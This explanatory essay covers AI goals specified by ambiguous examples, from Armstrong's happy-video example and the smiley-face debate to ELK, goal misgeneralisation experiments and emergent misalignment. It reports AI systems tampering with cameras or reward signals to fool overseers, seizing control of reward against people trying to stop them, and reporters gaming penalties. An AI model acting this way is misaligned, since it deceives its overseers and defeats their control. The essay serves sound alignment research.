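# Goals specified by ambiguous examples: why videos of happy people may be read as a request for more videos

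## The example and the terms it needs

Developers of AI systems often specify a goal by example. They collect instances of what they want and train a system on them, so they don't have to define things, such as happiness, that nobody knows how to define. But a set of examples usually fits more than one goal. A system may learn a goal that its developers did not intend, and it will look correct as long as both goals call for the same behaviour. People in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have argued about versions of this problem since the early 2000s.

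Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the startup Aligned AI, gave one version of the example its present form in 2022. In it, someone trains a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, on videos of happy people, hoping it will learn to make people happy. It might instead learn to make videos of happy people, and a sufficiently powerful AI with that goal could fill the universe with such videos.

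### Two reward functions for one set of videos

Armstrong writes D0 for the training data, meaning the collection of examples from which the system learns. Here D0 is the set of videos. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible, and it serves as the formal version of a goal. Armstrong picks out two reward functions that fit D0:

- R1, the intended reading: make humans happy.
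- R2, the video reading: make videos of happy humans.

Any reward function that fits the examples is a candidate goal. Armstrong acknowledges in a footnote that there will be many more than two, but he expects the simplest to fall into two rough families. Some, like R1, score the people filmed, and others, like R2, score the video feed. These are opposite ends of the process by which happiness reaches the system. A person feels happy, their face and voice show it, a camera records them in a file, and the system receives the file.

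R1 is only a sketch. Armstrong's wording covers both making more happy humans and making more humans happy. These are different goals, because an AI could achieve the first by creating new happy people without changing anyone alive today. Armstrong also concedes that the set-up grossly simplifies what a definition of "happy" would need.

Ideally, an AI would work out from D0 that R1 is the right goal, but Armstrong counts it as a success if the AI merely generates R1 as a candidate alongside R2. The AI can then ask people which of the two they meant, or maximise a cautious combination such as log R1 + log R2, which he expects to produce a great many videos and also a great many happy people. An AI that has formulated only R2 can do neither of these things.

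A reward function ranks outcomes, while a policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. Some training methods shape the policy directly, so the finished system may contain no explicit reward function. We can still ask which reward function its behaviour serves, and in this looser sense a trained system can have R2 as its goal even though its code never refers to videos.

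### Where the two goals come apart

Suppose R1 gives one point for each happy person and R2 gives one point for each video of a happy person. Four outcomes then score as follows.

| Outcome | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| A happy person on film | 1 | 1 |
| An unhappy person on film | 0 | 0 |
| A happy person whom nobody films | 1 | 0 |
| A generated video of a happy person who does not exist | 0 | 1 |

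D0 contains only outcomes of the kind in the top row. If the trainers add videos of unhappy people as counterexamples, the data also covers the second row, and the two functions still agree on every example. The remaining rows are separating cases, which are situations where two candidate goals recommend different things or give different labels. A happy person whom nobody films cannot appear in a collection of videos, however large.

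Separating cases tend to lie out of distribution, meaning they are unlike the situations the training data cover. In *Magical Categories*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky retells a story that he warns may not be true. Researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photographs of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect clouds. Their own test could not have exposed the error because its 100 photographs came from the same batch, which included no tanks in sunshine and no empty forest under cloud.

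Separating cases can arise in two ways, which Armstrong described in an earlier post, *Reward splintering for AI design*. One is that the system encounters a wider range of situations. In the post's example, an AI talks to people, who each then click a button to report being happy or disappointed with the conversation. In the training data, smiling and clicking "happy" go together almost perfectly, so the reward could be tracking either one. Later, a smiling person leaves without clicking, and a bored person clicks at random.

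In other cases the AI's own actions break a correlation that used to hold. The post gives the example of an AI whose job is to enforce the law. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. Once the AI is powerful enough to influence the law, "enforce the law" covers options that it didn't cover before. Armstrong suggests that an AI should treat this kind of change with extra caution.

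The happy videos belong mainly with the law example. As long as the system can only watch, or can obtain new footage only by pleasing people in front of a camera, a policy that serves R1 and a policy that serves R2 do the same things, so an observer who sees only this period can't tell them apart. Once the system can generate video, doing so serves R2. If it can also improve lives off camera, doing so serves R1, but those lives have no value under R2.

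The gap grows with the system's resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that the energy and material needed to keep one person happy for a day could instead store a million short clips. The clips are worth nothing under R1 but a million points under R2, where the person is worth at most one point, and only if somebody is filming. Under R2, any resources the system uses on people are therefore wasted, and the highest-scoring outcome may contain no people.

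The oddness of R2 is at most part of the reason this happens. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a label for a bundle of features that usually occur together: a feeling of well-being, certain chemicals in the brain, genuine smiles, and answering "I am happy" in a survey. But people with frozen facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a trivial program can print "I am happy" for ever. The exact boundary of the word matters little when it is only used to describe the world. It matters more when the word names a goal, because an AI that maximises happiness can sacrifice whatever falls outside the definition of happiness.

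### From smiling faces to happy videos

An earlier version of the example appeared in a dispute about smiles. In his magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots like those in Isaac Asimov's fiction would always be ambiguous, and that designers should give machines values instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, as the basic values that reward or discourage their behaviour.

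Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore advised against reducing its values to a single number and proposed a mother's love for each of her children as the model. His concern was how to add up happiness across people, and he assumed that the machine had learned what happiness is.

Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked that assumption. A mailing-list message, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), quotes an early form of his objection, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. He added that the machine would appear to work for as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace humans with mannequins. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) changed the mannequins to smiley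 faces, writing that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. His chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) repeats the idea with molecular-sized faces covering the galaxy. Hibbard complained in *Reply to AIRisk* that the passage showed more concern for dramatic effect than for truth.

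In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI trained on three smiles labeled positive and a handful of frowns, cats and vehicles labeled negative. After becoming a superintelligence, the AI encounters new things, including galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts the molecular faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them would both sort the training set without error. A person rejects the molecular faces at once because they know what the AI is for. Someone sorting artworks, for a different purpose, might just as readily say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling.

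Hibbard answered in 2003 that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which human happiness was linked to family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his own model of the world had never led him to consider replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". Whether a superintelligence would reason the same way was long disputed. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any human and would not be fooled by a molecular smiley face.

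He also pointed out that in his 2004 revision of the design, the machine would keep learning what happiness is, and agreement from the people around it would reinforce what it learned. Yudkowsky replied that this machine would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. This is the label reading, in which the goal is whatever the human raters would mark as "happy". It is an alternative to R1 wherever people supply the labels, including in the video example if somebody chose or marked the videos.

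Yudkowsky's smiley-face example relies on the difference between happiness and its outward expression. The machine produces smiles, or things shaped like them, with no happy person behind them. Armstrong's videos retain this difference, since an actor can smile on camera, and add a second one between an event and its recording. Because of this second difference, R2 fits the data even if every person in D0 is happy and every smile is sincere.

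This weakens Hibbard's answer about accurate recognition. A better recogniser can learn to reject a crude molecular face, but a faithful recording of a happy person is the kind of input it was trained on, and a recogniser that judges only the picture has no basis for scoring the recording lower than the living face. It would have to take account of where the picture came from. Hibbard's machine might be able to do that with its model of the world, but then the distinction would depend on the model rather than on the recogniser's accuracy.

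Armstrong calls the ability that an AI would need here concept extrapolation. His introduction to *concept extrapolation key posts* describes it as the skill of safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, defines it in nearly the same terms. Armstrong considers the skill unavoidable because he thinks training data are always insufficient. People have it to some degree, and he thinks an aligned AI would need more of it than they do.

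The case of the AI with the videos raises three questions. The first is how much D0 leaves open, and whether more videos or better ones would close the gap. The second is how a system that receives only files could formulate R1, a goal about people outside the files. The third is what the system should do while R1 and R2 both remain possible, since it may have to act before anyone can tell it which one they meant.

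## Why more videos do not settle the goal

A million more videos would help an AI choose between R1 and R2 only if some of them were more likely under one goal than the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, makes this precise.

The rule needs a probability for each example under each goal, and a reward function does not supply one by itself. So suppose that human raters watch clips and mark each one "happy" or "not happy" according to the goal they have in mind, with occasional slips. For a clip d and a goal R, P(d | R) is the probability that the raters would give the label they gave if R were their goal. Bayes' rule then states:

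P(R1 | D0) = P(R1) × P(D0 | R1) / P(D0)

The same equation holds for R2. Dividing one by the other cancels P(D0), the overall probability of the data. If the raters' slips on different clips are independent, this leaves:

P(R1 | D0) / P(R2 | D0) = P(R1) / P(R2) × P(d1 | R1) / P(d1 | R2) × … × P(dn | R1) / P(dn | R2)

The left-hand side is the posterior odds of R1 to R2, after the AI has seen the clips. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and each later factor is the likelihood ratio of one example.

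Suppose the AI starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of R1 over R2. It sees a clip of a sincerely happy person, which the raters have marked "happy". They would do this with probability 0.99 under either goal, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.99 = 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. A million such clips would not change the odds, and neither would a million clips of unhappy people marked "not happy". The clips do count against goals that would have produced different labels, such as making videos of crowds, so the AI can become almost certain that the goal is R1 or R2 without learning anything about which one it is.

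This result holds only if the ratio is exactly 1. A ratio of 1.001, repeated over a million independent clips, would be overwhelming evidence. The way a teacher picks examples, which the calculation leaves out, might produce a small difference of that kind. A clip that R1 and R2 would label differently has a much larger effect. If the trainers add one generated clip of a person who does not exist and mark it "not happy", that label might have probability 0.99 under R1 and 0.01 under R2. The odds in favor of R1 would then rise from 3:1 to 297:1.

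### How wrong labels favour the wrong reading

Separating cases help only if they are labeled correctly, and raters are especially likely to mislabel them. The raters might be following the rule "is happy", which goes with R1, or the rule "looks happy on video". The AI starts with odds of 1000 to 1 in favor of "is happy". Its data includes two clips of unhappy actors who smile convincingly, and the raters mark both as happy.

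Raters who were following "is happy" would have given each of these labels with a probability of only 0.01. Raters who were following "looks happy" would have given each one with a probability of 0.99. Each clip therefore divides the odds by 99:

1000 × (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.10

Two mistakes have reduced the odds from 1,000 to 1 to about 1 to 10, and a million correctly labelled clips of ordinary people would not raise them at all.

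The figure of 0.01 assumes that the raters hardly ever make mistakes. If the AI allows for a 10% error rate, each mislabelled clip divides the odds by about 10, so "is happy" is still ahead by about 10 to 1 after two clips. A third makes the odds roughly even, and a fourth puts "looks happy" ahead. Allowing for more errors slows the shift toward "looks happy" but doesn't reverse it, because the labels are still more probable under "looks happy". If the AI assumed that good acting always fools the raters, "is happy" would also give the two labels a probability of 0.99, and the odds would stay at 1000 to 1. A perfect model of the raters' errors would therefore stop the mislabelled clips from counting against "is happy", but wouldn't make them evidence for it.

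Labeling mistakes support the reading "what the raters would mark" more than any other. Every label is correct by definition under this reading, so nothing the raters mark can count against it. Evidence against it would have to come from somebody who knows more than the raters, such as the actors, who could report how they felt. Their reports would separate "is happy" from "what the raters would mark", but not from "what the actors would report".

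### What is true and what an observer would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry about an AI that could make its cameras show happy humans whatever was really happening. Their main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they like. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good.

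The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not predict what the tampered camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training questions come from situations simple enough that people can be confident of the answers.

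Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training as long as people label every example correctly. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms and reports what is true. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. If a robber takes the diamond and leaves a convincing image on the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is still there. In the happy-video example, the direct translator corresponds to "is happy" and the human simulator to the label reading. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator scores better because it makes the same mistakes.

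Better examples are the obvious remedy, and Christiano and colleagues try several ways of getting them. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training, but one that simulates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred, still gets it right. That reporter would fail only later, when a more capable AI used an attack that depended on physics no human understands.

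AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, which would extend the range of situations they can label. Christiano and colleagues answer that explaining a piece of knowledge to humans may take much more computation than training a network to use it. They also consider having people adopt whichever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then people could use it to label only the video itself. Better data rules out cruder simulators, but a more sophisticated simulator always fits the new data too.

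These arguments rest on strong assumptions. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), and they admit that a real system would be messier. They also look for a method that works in the worst case and requires few resources beyond those of ordinary training, so a single consistent counterexample is enough to rule out a proposal. The counterexamples therefore show that training on good labels could produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator, but not that it usually would.

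The main reply is that direct translation may be the more natural solution for a network to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what happened. Christiano and colleagues themselves find this plausible at first sight. In terms of Bayes' rule, the reply concerns the prior odds, which trainers can try to shift by penalising features that a human simulator is likely to have. They could penalise computation time, for example, but translation could be slower than simulation if the predictor models the world in very fine detail.

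A more elaborate penalty targets a statistical pattern produced by human inference. Suppose that, after actions with a certain innocuous-looking feature, the vault has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of stopping the robber. Humans do not know that this feature is linked to tampering. The diamond appears safe about half the time, and a direct translator attributes nearly all of these cases to tampering. A human simulator divides them evenly, reporting tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time. It reports tampering and a safe diamond together only 0.5% of the time, although independent events would coincide about 6% of the time. Trainers could penalise this negative correlation, but Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers to remove it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a simpler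 proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more, and counter it with a reporter that randomises its behaviour.

Some experimental evidence is encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, usually recovered the right answer anyway. So a network can represent the right answer even when it outputs a wrong one. But the researchers knew the right answers and could check the probes against them, which nobody could do with tampering that people can't detect.

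A similar ambiguity affects agents that learn their goals from rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, imagine that people send an agent a large reward when they are satisfied with something about the world, and leave it to work out what satisfied them. The agent may conclude that it was the sending of the reward, and the paper states that "no observation can refute that".

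As with the mislabelled clips, normal training does not distinguish a goal about the world from a goal about the signal, because every reward follows something people like and both goals predict it equally well. If the agent then tampers with the mechanism and receives a large reward while the people are miserable, that reward is a malfunction under the first goal but expected under the second. An agent that takes the signal as its goal has an incentive to seize control of it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

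Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that has a learned goal and plans in an environment it doesn't fully know. The agent must be able to consider that its goal might be about the signal, and it can't start out so biased against this possibility that it never acts on it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary on the site Towards AI, adds that the agent's actions must be varied enough to offer a way of interfering with the reward, and that an advanced agent must be likely to beat weaker opponents, in this case the people who want to stop it, whenever winning is possible.

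Critics reply that a trained system need not pursue reward at all. Reward shapes a system during training, much as natural selection shaped humans, and most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses both this objection and the comparison with evolution. If the critics are right, the data is still ambiguous, but the agent's goal depends on what training happens to instil rather than on how an ideal reasoner would weigh the two hypotheses.

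### What unlimited data can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the general form of this problem mathematically. It studies algorithms that infer a reward function from data such as an expert's demonstrations or people's choices between two recorded behaviours. The paper treats each kind of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations. If f(R') = f(R*), where R* is the true reward function and R' is a different one, then no amount of this data can tell the two apart.

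This ambiguity is often harmless. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, which no policy can change. In general, ambiguity does no damage if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues find that, for most kinds of data, this holds when the system looks for the best policy in the environment where it learned.

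Suppose people compare unlimited pairs of short behaviours, and make more errors when the two are close in value. A learner can then recover the reward of every transition that is possible in the environment from how often people make each choice. The errors help because faultless choices would show only which behaviour was better, not by how much. But the rewards for impossible transitions could still take any value, including the reward for generating video if the AI has no means of doing so during training. This becomes a problem when the environment changes, for example if the AI becomes able to generate video.

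Demonstrations leave the goal even more uncertain. Suppose an expert puts on a concert that leaves the crowd happy half the time and bored half the time. A reward of 1 for a happy crowd and 0 for a bored one gives the concert an expected reward of 0.5. Swapping the two rewards also gives 0.5, so an expert who goes by expected reward would behave identically under both. If a better venue makes the crowd happy nine times in ten, the concert's expected reward becomes 0.9 under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the effects of actions differ between training and deployment, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give those actions any expected value. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

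Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the AI can reach very different situations in the two environments, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. They suggest collecting data from several environments, which could reduce ambiguity that more data from a single environment cannot. Their results apply to finite environments that the learner can observe completely, so an AI that sees only video files probably faces more ambiguity.

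### When people's choices are a poor guide

Skalse and colleagues also assume that the learner has the right model of how a goal produces behaviour, and they acknowledge that real people rarely fit such models. If the model is wrong, more data can make a learner more confident in the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case a helpful assistant should cook them more often. Or she may like ice cream but eat vegetables she dislikes for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

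The confusion arises because people choose partly based on what they expect to come later. The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, while its value also includes the rewards people expect to follow. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed a model of choice that includes this anticipation. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, people choose according to that model, but the learning algorithm is built on the common assumption that they respond only to the rewards they see. When people compare single steps from the same starting point, with unlimited data the algorithm learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function. With longer sequences, it learns a blend of the two. Similarly, a rater who prefers a clip of a wedding to one of an empty street because the couple will probably be happy for years could teach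 an AI to value weddings for their own sake.

Even a slight blend can ruin the outcome. Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with an ordinary state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. An agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually waits a long time. If M = 100 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the ordinary state at each step, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. A learned reward might be correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Under this reward, going round the cycle earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

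Marklund and colleagues discuss a similar result from a 2018 experiment. An agent trained on human feedback in the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on the way to fetching a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high for a step that normally leads to success. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their exact definition of a blend is probably too strict for real cases.

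A learner could do better with a more accurate model of how people choose, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot supply one. The paper describes a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner produces that policy. Even someone who knew what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function. An AI that picked one to maximise could have a regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) at least half as large as the worst possible regret.

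A natural response is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some absurd pairs do very well on this measure:

- a reward function that is 0 everywhere, with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward;
- a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
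- the negative of that reward function, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Some pairs of a reward function and a way of pursuing it fit the behaviour but need little more than a description of the policy, which every fitting pair must contain anyway. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Someone who comforts a crying friend may be acting sensibly on a wish for her to feel better, or may want her to suffer but always choose the worst means to that end. Both explanations fit the behaviour and are about equally simple.

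Labelling videos is behaviour too, so the argument applies to the raters. The label reading corresponds to a reward function that gives 1 for whatever a rater marks, and it treats the rater as never making a mistake. The account in which the rater wants to pick out happy people but is sometimes fooled by actors must also specify which performances fool them. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for this kind of reason, realistic accounts of people generally need longer programs than absurd ones. But program length depends on the programming language, and one can construct a language in which the correct account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann's measure is also idealised, so it is separate from the bias towards simple rules that researchers observe in trained networks.

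One objection is that people infer one another's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't provide these assumptions, but they hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest. In the video example, one assumption might be that raters who labeled an unhappy actor as happy would want to correct the label if they learned the actor was unhappy.

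## Which reading trained systems adopt

Researchers can study how a trained system handles ambiguous examples by creating the ambiguity on purpose. They train a system on data that fit two goals equally well, then observe what it does in a situation where the goals call for different actions. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2022 and used small agents in video games. Most of the newer ones fine-tune language models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

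### CoinRun and other games

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They changed the game so that the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, "get the coin" and "move right" therefore earned the same reward.

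When the coin was then moved to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system acts competently in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal, meaning an unintended goal that matched the intended one in training. Training on varied levels did not prevent this because the coin was at the end of every level, so the agent could get the coin just by running to the end.

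When just 2% of the training levels put the coin in a random place instead of at the far right, the agent missed it far less often, and randomising more levels helped further. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers measured how often this happens with an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only on coins at the far right reached the visible coin slightly more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

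Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment, averaging over ten training runs, and found hardly any such influence. Their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. They also found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

"Move right" was only one of several proxy goals that fitted the agent's behaviour. Another was to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. The agent also contained a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had therefore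 produced two different proxy goals in the same agent, moving right and reaching the wall, and nobody could have noticed the difference while the wall was solid.

Running to the wrong place could also be mere incompetence, so Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether behaviour is directed at a goal. They calculate the probability of an observed path τ in two ways. The first assumes that an agent was pursuing some reward function R, and averages over the possible ones:

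p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × P(R), summed over every R

A system's path can be explained in two ways. The agent explanation assumes that the system was pursuing a goal. The device explanation assumes that it followed a fixed rule linking each input to a move, and averages over such rules. If the reward is low but the agent explanation is more probable, the system has misgeneralised its goal. In a grid of squares, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a probability of about e^−14 on the agent explanation and e^−30 on the device explanation. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the probabilities were about e^−72 on the agent explanation and e^−69 on the device explanation, which left a 7% chance that an agent had produced it. The researchers constructed these paths by hand and acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

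In other games in the two papers, separating cases did not always work as well as they did in CoinRun. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though the location no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

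Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a game where an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. It had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so its training contained the information it needed. But an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in short episodes that training didn't correct the error. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, removed the error.

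In another of their games, the agent's own progress created the case that separated the two readings, as in the happy-video example. The agent earned a reward for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, cutting faster was always better, so its experience fitted both "cut trees sustainably" and "cut trees as fast as possible". Once it was skilled enough for the difference to matter, it cut down nearly everything and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to cut sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and could not learn from the mistake.

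A system that has finished training may also fail to correct a mistake when it receives evidence of one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow its partner. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it kept following despite repeated penalties and scored worse than an agent that moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have detected the problem.

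### Simplicity bias and shortcuts

The CoinRun data gave no reason to prefer "move right" over "get the coin", so the preference must have come from the learner. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to adopt a proxy goal when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, perhaps because it relies on simpler features or because the agent gets to pursue it more often. They trained one agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for the chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. The keys had been a means to the reward and came up more often than the reward itself.

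Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to settle on the simplest rule that fits its data. Shortcut learning occurs when that rule relies on something that just happens to accompany what the developers care about. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there was none, whatever the animal looked like.

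A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose snow fills much of the frame, so the classifier registers it as +3 in every wolf picture and its absence as −3 in every husky picture. The shape of the animal's face is a fainter signal, +1 for wolves and −1 for huskies. The classifier multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the two results and answers "wolf" if the total is positive. Both weights start at zero, and after each error training changes them in proportion to the strength of the signals. The weight on snow therefore grows three times as fast. When the weight on the face reaches 1, the weight on snow is 3, and a husky standing in snow scores

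3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8

so the classifier calls it a wolf. The face alone would have sorted every training picture correctly, but the classifier had no reason to rely on it. A million more wolves in snow would leave the weights in the ratio of 3 to 1. Pictures of huskies in snow would reduce the weight on snow and raise the weight on the face.

Classifiers also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Shah and colleagues mention another classifier, which was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It was more likely to report pneumonia in images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health, so it had partly learned to recognise the hospital.

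"Simple" has to mean simple for the particular learner, and this limits how much the idea explains. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Explaining this by saying that colour is the simpler feature for this network is circular if the only evidence is that the network chose it. Shah and colleagues concede that goal misgeneralisation, as a framework, doesn't predict which goal a system will learn.

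### Language models and narrow examples

Unlike a game agent, a language model has already learned from a huge amount of human text, but it can still pick up an unintended rule from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a conversation in which a computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. All ten had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question".

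Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond the training task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding answers that contained security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts, especially GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data fitted both a narrow reading, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be a harmful assistant", and the models' answers to unrelated questions followed the broad reading at least sometimes.

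Two control experiments help explain the result. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples still contained insecure code, but the user had asked for it, so the examples no longer supported the reading that the assistant is harmful.

Another result from Betley and colleagues involves no harmful answers. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), models trained on outdated bird names began to answer as if they were living in the 19th century, which Betley and colleagues call weird generalisation. The broad reading is a reasonable explanation of the data, since a writer who consistently used those names probably lived then, but a developer who only wanted old bird names would not have asked for it.

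A broad reading of the training examples can be easier to learn than a narrow one, even though the narrow one changes less of the model's behaviour. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared a solution that makes a model harmful in general with one that makes it harmful only in the training domain. The general solution was much easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). A popular explanation is that the model has already learned from human writing what harmful characters are like. Strengthening such a character may take less change than learning to be harmful about one subject and helpful about everything else.

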